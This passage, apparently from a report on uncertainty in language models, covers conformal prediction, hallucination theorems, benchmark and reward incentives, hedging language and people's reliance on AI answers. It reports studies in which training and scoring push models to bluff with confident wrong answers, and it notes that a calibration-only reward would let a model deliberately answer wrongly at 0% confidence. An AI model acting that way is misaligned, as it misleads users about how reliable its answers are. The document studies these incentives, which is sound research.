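Conformal prediction turns a confidence score into a set of answers with a guarantee attached. It starts with n held-out examples whose right answers are known. For each one, the researcher calculates how badly the right answer fitted the model's prediction, for instance as 1 minus the probability the model gave it. To allow an error rate of α, the threshold is the score at position

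$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

when the scores run from lowest to highest (the brackets mean rounding up). For a new question, the set contains every answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

With 99 examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th score is 0.85, the set includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.15. For example, if the model gives 0.62 to €30, 0.25 to €45 and 0.13 to a free bag, the set contains €30 and €45.

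The set is guaranteed to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. This is because the new example's score, when ranked with the 99 old scores, is equally likely to take any of the 100 positions, so it has a 90% chance of being in the first 90. If ties never occur, the true rate is also at most 91% here. The model doesn't have to be calibrated, or even good, but a poor model will produce large sets that are of little use.

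The 90% is an average over questions, so a system could be right on 99% of easy questions and a much smaller share of hard ones and still meet it. The method is also hard to apply to free text, because nobody can list every possible answer. Researchers have adapted it by limiting it to multiple choice, by using the held-out examples to decide when to stop sampling, or by deleting doubtful claims from a long answer until the rest meets the target.

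The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, meaning that the old and new examples could swap places without changing the probabilities. An agent's steps generally don't meet this condition, because each one depends on the steps before it. If a booking agent records the wrong departure city, its later searches may be very unlike the held-out examples, and the 90% guarantee no longer applies to them. A developer could instead treat each complete task as one example. This restores the guarantee if future tasks resemble the old ones, but only for the task as a whole, not for any particular step.

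### How the methods compare

The table draws on comparisons by Oh and colleagues and Lin and colleagues.

| Method | Access needed | Running cost | Theoretical support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | Information theory |
| P(True) | Token probabilities | One short extra query | Mainly experimental |
| Semantic entropy | Text only, in the discrete version | Five to ten extra answers, plus comparisons | Information theory, applied to meanings |
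| Stated confidence | Text only | A few extra tokens | None |
| Probes | Internal activations and labelled answers | Almost none after training | Mainly experimental |
| Several versions of a model | Usually the model's weights | One run per version | Bayesian probability |
| Conformal prediction | Any score, plus labelled examples | The cost of the score | Coverage guarantee, if examples are exchangeable |

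Information theory justifies the entropy methods as measures of how spread out a model's answers are, but it doesn't show that concentrated answers are correct.

In recent tests on single answers, methods that compare repeated samples have generally done best. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 methods by their average performance on seven measures, using four small open models that answered without showing their reasoning. The top two, Deg and EigV, score the similarity between sampled answers without sorting them into strict groups. Deg is essentially the average difference between pairs of answers. The probability of the whole answer ranked next, though it needs only one run. Methods in which the model assesses itself came after that.

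Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only text, on four models including GPT-5-mini, and found that none was consistently best. Methods that combined different signals did well in most conditions. One of them, BSDetector, weights agreement among repeated answers at 70% and the model's own assessment of its answer at 30%.

Most of these scores aren't percentages. To convert them, a user has to fit a curve that maps scores to rates of correct answers, which requires some labelled examples. Wang and Zhang set aside 50 labelled examples for adjustments of this kind.

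Compute matters most when the methods that need only a model's text output differ widely in quality. For models that also process images, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that sampling methods were best at separating right answers from wrong ones, but they used up to 11 times as much compute as a single answer. Stated confidence needed almost no extra compute but had an average AUROC of only 0.58. P(True) was the best low-compute alternative, but it requires access to token probabilities.

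## Why training makes models sound too sure

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the text of an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it using example conversations, people's ratings and automated grading of its answers. Pretraining leads a model to invent some facts, and much of post-training rewards it for stating them without hedging.

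### Facts that appear only once

A model can invent facts even if its training text contains no errors. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that calibrated models must do so at some minimum rate. "Calibrated" here refers to how often a model generates a statement, not to the confidence it reports. If a calibrated model generates certain statements with a probability of one in a million each, then each must account for, on average, one in a million of the statements in real text.

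One example is posts about who ate what for lunch, where and when. Suppose the training text has 1,000 such posts, and 500 of them describe a lunch that no other post mentions. A standard estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses that share, one half, as the chance that the next post will describe a lunch missing from the training text. At least about half of a calibrated model's lunch posts must therefore describe unseen lunches. But the model can't tell real unseen lunches from imaginary ones, and there are vastly more imaginary ones, so almost all of its posts about unseen lunches will be false.

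In the simplest version of the theorem, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

$$\text{hallucination rate}\ \geq\ m-\text{miscalibration}-\frac{300\,|F|}{|H|}-\frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here n is the number of training documents, m is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by n, |F| is the number of true statements of this kind, and |H| is the number of plausible false ones. The last two terms in the formula are tiny when falsehoods far outnumber facts and the training collection is large.

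The theorem covers only arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern predicts. It assumes that every training document is true and contains at most one such fact, and that the model writes without a prompt. These conditions favor the model, so real models probably do worse. The theorem also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This matters a good deal because, as *Innovation* (2026) points out, a version of the bound with weaker assumptions becomes uninformative once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

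*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to models that are given a question and can reply "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a billion training examples, the theorem's correction terms lower that figure by only about one percentage point.

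Fabrication still isn't inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know". It never invents anything, but it isn't calibrated in the theorem's sense, because it never produces the unseen facts that real text contains. The theorem describes a conflict between imitating text and stating only truths, and post-training can ease that conflict by making a model imitate text less closely.

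The theorem also does not explain why a model would get arithmetic wrong, or get facts wrong that appear many times in its training text. The capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. Titles of books and articles usually appear many times too, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors have other causes, such as a network's limited capacity to store titles.

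The theorem also doesn't prevent a model from reporting its doubt. A model that invents a birthday could add that the date has about one chance in 365 of being right. Pretraining tends to produce usable probabilities, because a model that systematically gave some kinds of text too much probability could predict better by lowering it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining, but noticeably less so after post-training.

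### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Guessing therefore gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday at random.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine score answers in this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a helpful answer with factual errors. The nine include SWE-bench, in which models repair real software. A model scores 0 for a faulty repair and also for saying it isn't sure how to fix the problem. Giving a model a search tool doesn't change the incentive, because guessing still improves its expected score when the search finds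 nothing.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises the argument and compares two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% of the questions right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors. When told that only right answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini guessed too and got slightly more right than o4-mini, 21.8% against 20.2%.

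Evaluations affect models indirectly, because developers use test scores to choose training data and methods, and to decide which model to release. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations.

Reinforcement learning applies the same arithmetic directly. A model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. For reasoning problems, a right answer usually scores 1 and a wrong one 0. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the small open model Qwen2.5-7B this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the trained model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence on every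 question would get the same ECE and AUROC. On six other sets of questions, accuracy hardly changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Charging for errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence threshold t and charge t/(1 − t) points for each error, while "I don't know" still scores 0. The expected score for answering is then

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

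which is positive only when p is greater than t. At a threshold of 75% the penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2.) A coin-flip guess then scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average, so a model that is only half sure should decline. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, the rule that AA-Omniscience uses, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9.

Many exams for people have penalized wrong answers. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the question, and to do so in the mainstream tests that developers already compete on. A single model can then adjust its caution to the penalty. If the penalty is hidden, no imperfect model can do best under both heavy and light penalties, because heavy ones favor cautious models and light ones favor bold models.

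Kalai and colleagues tested the effect on four leading models of late 2025, using SimpleQA's 4,326 questions. They added a safeguard in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The table gives each model's average score per question, without and with the safeguard.

| Model | Accuracy, scoring rule not stated | Score with a stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 without, 0.61 with | 0.46 without, 0.55 with |
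| GPT-5 | 0.49 without, 0.42 with | 0.18 without, 0.30 with |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 without, 0.36 with | 0.22 without, 0.26 with |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 without, 0.34 with | 0.14 without, 0.17 with |

The safeguard reduced errors in every model, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it each time. When the penalty was stated, the safeguard raised every score.

The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by declining every question. Newer models make fewer errors. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Fable 5.2 got 79% of questions right and about 12% wrong. With those results, it would score 43 out of 100 at a penalty of 3, but −29 at a penalty of 9 unless it declined more often when told the penalty.

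Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a practical weakness of stated penalties, which is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it must be before it answers. The right threshold also depends on the harm an error would do. A wrong guess at what an acronym stands for would do little harm, while a wrong figure for the number of people a lift can carry could lead to someone being injured. Even a model that follows stated thresholds perfectly would have to estimate the stakes itself in most conversations.

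### Raters and hedged answers

Developers also train models on people's preferences. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The main model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters dislike hedges, the main model will learn to avoid them.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models from 2023, using 284 multiple-choice questions and 49 prompts. When they asked only the question, just 5% of answers expressed any confidence or doubt. When they also asked the models to express their certainty, about 65% did.

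Across all the prompts, 20% of answers contained an expression of certainty, such as "I'm confident", and 14% contained a hedge. The wording carried some information, because 68% of the hedged answers were wrong, but so were 47% of the confident ones.

The team compared models at different stages of training to find where the habit began. Models fresh from pretraining hedged more often than they expressed certainty, and models trained on human preferences did the reverse. The team then used an open reward model to score replies to questions about capital cities, where each reply was only an opening such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

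The preference data behind that reward model showed a much smaller bias. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters liked plain statements best. Hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, which could explain part of the small gap in hedging.

Plain statements are risky because readers take them as confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capitals, together with the opening words of an AI system's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. Participants chose to rely on it nearly 90% of the time whether the opening was confident or plain, but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged.

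In a longer game of 50 questions, participants saw whole answers and learned after each one whether they had been right to rely on it. One group, for whom the system's wording always matched its accuracy, made the right choice 97% of the time. Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. They chose correctly 76% of the time in that stretch and only 86% of the time afterwards, although the wording was reliable from then on. A third group saw five hedged right answers instead, and chose correctly 98% of the time afterwards. The figures are rough because each group had 25 people, all from the United States, but early overconfidence harmed later choices more than early caution did.

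Later research also shows that models often become overconfident in post-training. Damani and colleagues cite several such results, including a 2025 study of human-feedback training by Jixuan Leng and colleagues. It is harder to say how much of the overconfidence comes from raters, because rewarding only right answers also pushes models toward overconfidence. The outcome also varies between developers. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on ConfidenceBench, as described earlier.

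### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that bluffing no longer pays. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty, the squared gap between q and the outcome. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), as shown earlier. The expected reward is therefore

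$$p-\left[(q-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the model earns the highest average reward, p², by reporting a confidence q equal to p, the answer's chance of being right. Since p² grows with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% earns 0.36 on average and reporting 100% earns 0.20.

The reward must include both correctness and calibration. If developers rewarded only calibration, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Adding a reward for correctness doesn't prevent this under every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score is proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. With that rule, a model that gave an answer with 50% confidence and was right half the time would receive an average reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would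 receive a higher reward, 0, for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

This reward gives a model a little credit even for a poor guess, if the model reports suitably low confidence in it. So unlike a penalty for errors, it doesn't teach the model to decline to answer.

On HotpotQA, the new reward reduced the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy stayed about the same (62.1% compared with 63.0%). Most of the gain came from the reward itself. Prompting the conventionally trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced its ECE only to 0.34, while the model trained with the new reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip that reasoning.

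The improvement was smaller on unfamiliar material. On the six other sets of questions, the model's ECE was 0.21, less than half the conventionally trained model's 0.46 but still large. The model also sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right.

### What a model learns about itself

A model trained to report accurate confidence might learn to recognise its mistakes, or it might learn something simpler that usually gives the same result. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, where metacognition means judging one's own knowledge. They trained ten small open models, each with a probe attached, to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from different categories than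 the training questions.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the probe's estimate correlated with accuracy at 0.73, though part of that rise may come from using a probe instead of stated numbers.

The researchers then compared the trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how concentrated the model's probability was on any one option, from 0 for an even spread to 1 for complete certainty. The two can differ sharply. If a model gives 95% to a wrong option and splits the rest evenly among the other three, its accuracy is about 0.02 and its consistency about 0.82.

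On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, confidence followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics absent from its training questions, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81), and it was often confident on questions where it reliably chose a wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the success rate of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was far lower.

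Models trained on arithmetic showed the same switch when the researchers tested them on science and medicine. Across all the test questions, confidence tracked consistency more closely, and accuracy less closely, as the questions became less similar to the training set. Confidence also began to track consistency early in training. It began to track accuracy later, and only on questions similar to the training material.

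Yax and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. A model can detect how strongly it favors an answer to any question, but it can learn how often it is right about a topic only from questions with known answers. It may be unable to distinguish a firmly held false belief from a true one, which is also why semantic entropy misses self-consistent errors.

The experiment used small, compressed models that answered without reasoning, so larger models may learn more. Damani and colleagues used a different training method and did not separate the two signals, but their results were also weaker on questions unlike the training material. Consistency is still useful on unfamiliar questions, because a model whose answers vary is often wrong. If the pattern holds for agents, a travel company that trained its booking agent on past fare questions could expect useful confidence figures for similar fares.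 But if the agent had firmly learned an outdated visa rule, it would probably still be highly confident in that rule after the training.

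## How models put uncertainty into words

A booking agent that is 60% sure of a baggage fee can tell the traveller so in several ways, or not at all. Its wording determines how well the traveller can take that uncertainty into account.

### Seven forms of expression

| Form | Example | What it tells the reader | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "I'm 60% sure the bag costs €30" | How sure the model is | Why it is unsure, and what else the fee might be |
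| Hedge | "The bag probably costs €30" | That this claim is in some doubt | How much doubt |
| Range | "The bag costs €30 to €45" | How far off the answer could be | The chance that the true fee lies outside the range |
| List of alternatives | "The bag costs €30 or €45, or it's free" | Which other answers are possible | Which is likeliest, and whether the list is complete |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming an economy fare, the bag costs €30" | What the user can correct | Any doubt that remains if the assumption holds |
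| Refusal to answer | "I don't know the fee" | That the user must look elsewhere | A guess that might have been useful |
| Note of what was not checked | "I haven't opened the airline's fee page" | Where to look first | How likely the answer is to be wrong |

One sentence can combine these forms. "Assuming an economy fare, the bag probably costs €30, but I haven't opened the airline's fee page" gives the traveller an assumption to correct, a rough level of doubt and a place to check. An overseer can also easily check whether the agent opened the fee page, because its trajectory shows which pages it opened.

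Percentages are the easiest form to test against results, because a word such as "probably" first needs an agreed meaning. *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that human experts should state their confidence explicitly for the same reason. It describes climate forecasts so imprecise that readers could infer more confidence than the scientists intended. But a research review by the fact-checking charity Full Fact warns that many people of average literacy find numbers hard to understand.

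A range is fully informative only if it comes with the chance that it contains the true value. *Presenting and communicating uncertainty*, a guide for analysts, gives the example of a survey in which 80% of people choose one answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 75% to 85%. A model that writes "€30 to €45" usually gives no confidence level.

### From phrases to probabilities

To test whether hedges match results, researchers must convert each phrase into a number, traditionally by asking people. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people sentences in which a named speaker called something "likely", "doubtful" or one of 12 other phrases. Participants estimated the probability the speaker had in mind, in steps of five percentage points. The statements were about private matters, such as whether someone's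 boss has two pets, so participants had little reason to bring in their own beliefs.

As a group, people ranked the phrases in a sensible order, but individuals assigned them quite different numbers. On average, the most common number for a phrase accounted for only 27.6% of responses. A single number for "probably" therefore describes a population much better than it describes any one reader.

Belem and colleagues asked ten models of the time the same questions as the human participants. Seven models matched the group's answers better than a typical participant did. GPT-4's answers, for example, agreed with 24.4% of people's responses, while an individual person's agreed with 17.6%.

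The models did less well when the statements could be checked against general knowledge, such as facts about capital cities. They were still asked what the speaker believed, but the six best models gave numbers that were 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones. For the word "possible", the gap reached 49.5 points. People's readings shifted much less. ChatGPT made a similar error when writing headlines about scientists who considered a finding "probable". It wrote that they "conclude" that humans are driving climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism. These models were from 2024, but the same problem could affect any study that uses a model to rate how firm a sentence sounds, because the rating may partly depend on whether the model would classify the sentence as true.

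In 2025, Tao and colleagues built a much larger collection of rated hedges. They had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, answer 200 questions at five levels of confidence, and sampled 10,000 sentences from the answers. Five people rated each sentence from 0 to 100. The team then removed ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for the intended level, which left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. They kept only the 1,622 sentences that still had at least three ratings.

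The team also trained a small language model to predict a sentence's average rating. Its typical error (root mean squared error) was about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 when asked directly. It ran on a local computer at almost no cost. However, the filtering had removed most of the disagreement between raters, so the 7-point figure understates how far a prediction may be from a particular reader's interpretation. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that one person could reasonably read "I believe the answer is apple" as 30% and another as 70%, and suggest predicting a spread of readings instead of an average.

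With this tool they could compare hedges with the stated percentages described earlier. The table gives the AUROC of each on SimpleQA.

| Model | Hedges, question only | Hedges, when told to hedge if unsure | Stated percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Claude Sonnet 4's statements of uncertainty were far more informative in words than in numbers, while the reverse was true of GPT-5. Developers therefore have to test both forms on the model they plan to use. Telling the models to hedge reduced Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error (ECE) from 0.54 to 0.20 but left GPT-5's at 0.47.

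Training can make a model hedge by default. Tao and colleagues measured the semantic entropy of Qwen3-8B, a small model, on 200 questions and trained it on sentences that expressed a matching level of doubt. On a different set of questions, without any special prompt, the AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 and their ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.28.

### Faithful expression

Calibration compares a model's wording with the facts, while faithful expression compares it with the model's own confidence. A faithful model states a claim firmly when its confidence is high and hedges when it is low. The distinction matters because a model can't correct a false belief by changing its wording, but it can avoid expressing more confidence than it has.

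Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, used a measure that Gal Yona, Roee Aharoni and Mor Geva had proposed the year before. It splits a response into N claims. Each claim has a firmness d, from 0 to 1, and an internal confidence c. The faithfulness of the response is

$$F=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|d_n-c_n\right|$$

A second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rates the firmness. To estimate the confidence, the researchers ask the question 20 more times. Each new answer scores 1 if it supports the claim, 0.5 if it doesn't address it, and 0 if it contradicts it, and the confidence is the average score. If 10 answers support a €30 bag fee, 4 don't mention it and 6 contradict it, the confidence is 12/20, or 0.6.

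Suppose the booking agent writes, "The flight leaves at 9:40 and the bag costs €30." Both claims have a firmness of 1, and the agent's confidence is 0.95 in the first and 0.6 in the second. The differences are 0.05 and 0.4, so the faithfulness is 1 − 0.45/2 = 0.775. If the agent writes that the bag "probably" costs €30, and the rater gives that a firmness of 0.7, the faithfulness rises to 0.925.

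A faithful answer can still be wrong. If 18 of the 20 repeated answers support €30 and the other two contradict it, then "almost certainly €30", with a firmness of 0.9, is perfectly faithful even if the airline charges €45.

Wording can also be accurate on average but unfaithful to the agent's internal confidence. Suppose an agent says "probably", with a firmness of 0.7, about 100 different fees and gets 70 right, so its wording is calibrated. If its internal confidence was 0.95 for half of the fees and 0.45 for the other half, the wording was still off by 0.25 every time, and the traveller can't tell which half to check.

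To score a model on a whole set of questions, researchers average its faithfulness at each level of confidence, then weight the levels equally. Otherwise, a model that was confident about most questions could score well by always sounding sure. A score of 1 means the model's wording fully matches its confidence, and researchers usually take 0.5 to mean the two are unrelated.

That reading fits only a model that always sounds certain. Its faithfulness on each claim equals its confidence, which averages 0.5 over all levels from 0 to 1. A model that gave every claim a firmness of 0.5 would score 0.75, because its wording would be off by 0.25 on average, but that wording would tell readers just as little about its confidence. A score can therefore rise from 0.5 towards 0.75 because the model places its hedges better or just because it hedges more.

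### How faithful models are

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and early 2025 on ten question sets, from trivia to mathematics. With no instruction about uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The models often answered with a firmness near 1 even when their confidence was very low. The researchers then tried four short prompts telling the models to express uncertainty. Even with the best prompt for each model and question set, the averages reached only 0.50 to 0.62, and no prompt was consistently best.

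Methods meant to improve ordinary calibration could make faithfulness worse. One of them prompts the model to recall relevant facts and reflect on them before giving its confidence. In tests of four models on four sets of questions, it reduced faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29.

MetaFaith, the team's method, requires no training. A model such as GPT-4o writes a system prompt (instructions that apply to the whole conversation) for the model under test. The most effective version describes the tested model as good at sensing what it does and doesn't know, and includes examples of hedging language. It raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request to express uncertainty, with little effect on accuracy. Human judges preferred its answers to those produced by the simple request 83% of the time.

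On PopQA, MetaFaith raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.57 to 0.75, which is what a model would get by sounding moderately confident in every answer. Across the four models tested this way, prompts with only the examples of hedging language produced between about half and three-quarters of the full gain. The rest came from telling the model that it was good at judging its own knowledge, so the method does more than give the model hedging words. But the scores alone can't show how much of the improvement came from putting hedges in the right places.

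The measure is also somewhat noisy. Gemini's firmness ratings correlated at about 0.67 with people's ratings, for both short answers and longer texts.

### Whether models have a code of their own

A model could be unfaithful by ordinary standards but still use its phrases consistently. For example, it might write "perhaps" whenever it is 90% confident and "probably" whenever it is 60% confident. This would mislead most readers, but a travel company that knew the pattern could work out how confident the model was.

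*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) looked for such codes in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 question sets. The researchers told each model to use at most one hedge per sentence when unsure. For each phrase that appeared often enough, they averaged the model's internal confidence over the sentences containing it, again estimating confidence from repeated answers. They treated the absence of a hedge as a phrase too.

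The confidence levels behind different phrases were close together. Their standard deviation was 8% to 29% of their average, and it was smallest for the two Gemini 3 models. Phrases also changed meaning between tasks. When Liu and Cohan used a phrase's average to predict GPT-5's confidence in new sentences, the error was 0.11 on the same set of questions and 0.26 on a different set.

For most models, the presence of a hedge carries some information, but the choice between "perhaps" and "probably" carries little. When sentences with no hedge were included, Qwen3-32B's rankings of phrases on different sets of questions had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation fell to 0.27 when the researchers left those sentences out. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 0.86 to 0.39. The ranking stayed stable for one small model, Qwen3-1.7B.

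Liu and Cohan also tested a MetaFaith-style prompt on four models. The confidence levels behind different phrases moved closer together in all four, and in Llama 3.1 8B their spread fell from 29% to 13% of the average. This supports the suspicion that such prompts work partly by softening a model's language in general. The study covers only English sentences with a single hedge, so models may still convey finer differences in longer explanations.

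### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks a model to communicate uncertainty whenever that uncertainty would or should influence what the user does. The model should be more explicit when it is less sure or when an error would do more harm. OpenAI ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

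By default, the model should use everyday phrases and avoid percentages unless a user or developer requests them. "I think" suits a leading guess that may well be wrong, and "if my information is up to date" also gives the reason for the doubt. For uncertain quantities, the document recommends round numbers or ranges, such as "100-150 species" rather than "127 species" for the large animals that died out in the last ice age. Words make conversation more natural, but they convey uncertainty less reliably because people read the same phrase differently and models use such phrases loosely.

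Several of OpenAI's examples show other ways to express uncertainty. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the model should assume they mean the city in New York, answer, and mention that there are other Rochesters. If a user asks for a poem with exact syllable counts and the model is very unsure of them, it should suggest that the user double-check. If a user asks for the MD5 hash (a fixed-length code computed from a text) of an unusual word, the model should admit that it isn't sure and recommend a tool. OpenAI counts "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash as a violation, though a lesser one than the wrong hash with no hedge.

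These passages are guidelines, the document's weakest level of instruction, which a user can override just by implying a different preference. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August 2026 update that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises.

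The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude treats calibration as part of honesty. It says Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this conflicts with an official body's position. Claude should also acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when it is relevant, and avoid conveying a belief with more or less confidence than it has. The last of these is close to the definition of faithful expression. OpenAI's rule of thumb depends more on the consequences for the user, so it gives a model more reason to leave out a doubt that would make no difference to the user.

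Microsoft's simpler rule for product designers is to match the certainty of the wording to how well the system performs. A reliable system can use "will" or "is", and a less reliable one should use "might" or "probably". This helps set expectations for a whole product. But if every answer gets the same wording, users can't tell from it which answers are more likely to be right, as with the booking agent that said "probably" about all 100 fees.

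### How much hedging is too much

Developers disagree about how often models should hedge, and user feedback has pushed some to reduce it. OpenAI said that its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant had fewer unnecessary caveats, and that it made the change in response to user feedback. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model shouldn't just answer "it's hard to say" when it could report what is known. Anthropic's constitution also lists needless disclaimers as a fault. Caveats take time to read, and a warning on every answer doesn't help readers decide which answers to check.

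The case for more hedging rests on models' default behavior. In Liu and colleagues' tests, models stated doubtful claims almost as firmly as possible when nobody asked them to hedge. The user feedback behind the push for fewer caveats also measures what people like, and the research on raters found that people can prefer plain statements that they then trust too much.

OpenAI's ranking of outcomes helps to locate the disagreement, because it gives an order but no distances. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 1 point, a hedged right answer 0.8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −3. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected scores are

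$$\text{plain: }4p-3\qquad \text{hedged: }1.8p-1\qquad \text{no answer: }0$$

The model should then decline to answer when its confidence is below about 56%, hedge between 56% and 91%, and answer plainly above that. If hedges annoy users so much that a hedged right answer is worth only 0.4, the hedged score becomes 1.4p − 1, and hedging is best only between about 71% and 77%. People who agree about the model's confidence may therefore disagree about whether it should hedge, simply because they differ on how much a hedge reduces an answer's value to the reader.

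Whether a caveat is worth including depends on the task. A caveat on a film recommendation is mostly clutter, but one on a non-refundable fare can save the traveller the price of a ticket. Both complaints can also be true of the same model, which may hedge too much on claims it is sure of and too little on claims it isn't. The faithfulness measure penalises both errors equally. Changing the total number of hedges fixes one error but may worsen the other, so it is more useful to move hedges from claims the model is sure of to claims it isn't.

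## How people respond to an AI's stated uncertainty

A hedge or a confidence percentage helps only if it changes what the reader does. Researchers test this by measuring reliance, how far a person accepts or acts on an AI system's output. In most of the experiments below, people could see an AI's answer while they answered questions, and different groups saw its uncertainty worded or displayed differently.

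### When the AI just answers

People become much less willing to say "I don't know" when an AI offers an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants could answer or decline each of six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. Some had access to answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the rest had no AI.

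The researchers picked details that online text rarely mentions, so the model was nearly always wrong. People therefore can't have been sensibly deferring to a reliable tool. For the same reason, the results don't show how much harm AI advice does in ordinary use, where it is often right. GPT-5.5 and other newer models frequently got all but the hardest question right.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the questions and people with AI declined 6%. In the other four, when nothing was at stake, people without AI declined between 17% and 44%, and people with AI between 1% and 3%. In the last three experiments, the researchers also scored the answers. With no money at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right (9.2% of the questions, compared with 27.5%), so some of them must have given up correct answers they could have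 reached alone. One experiment measured confidence, which averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, and the effect was just as large.

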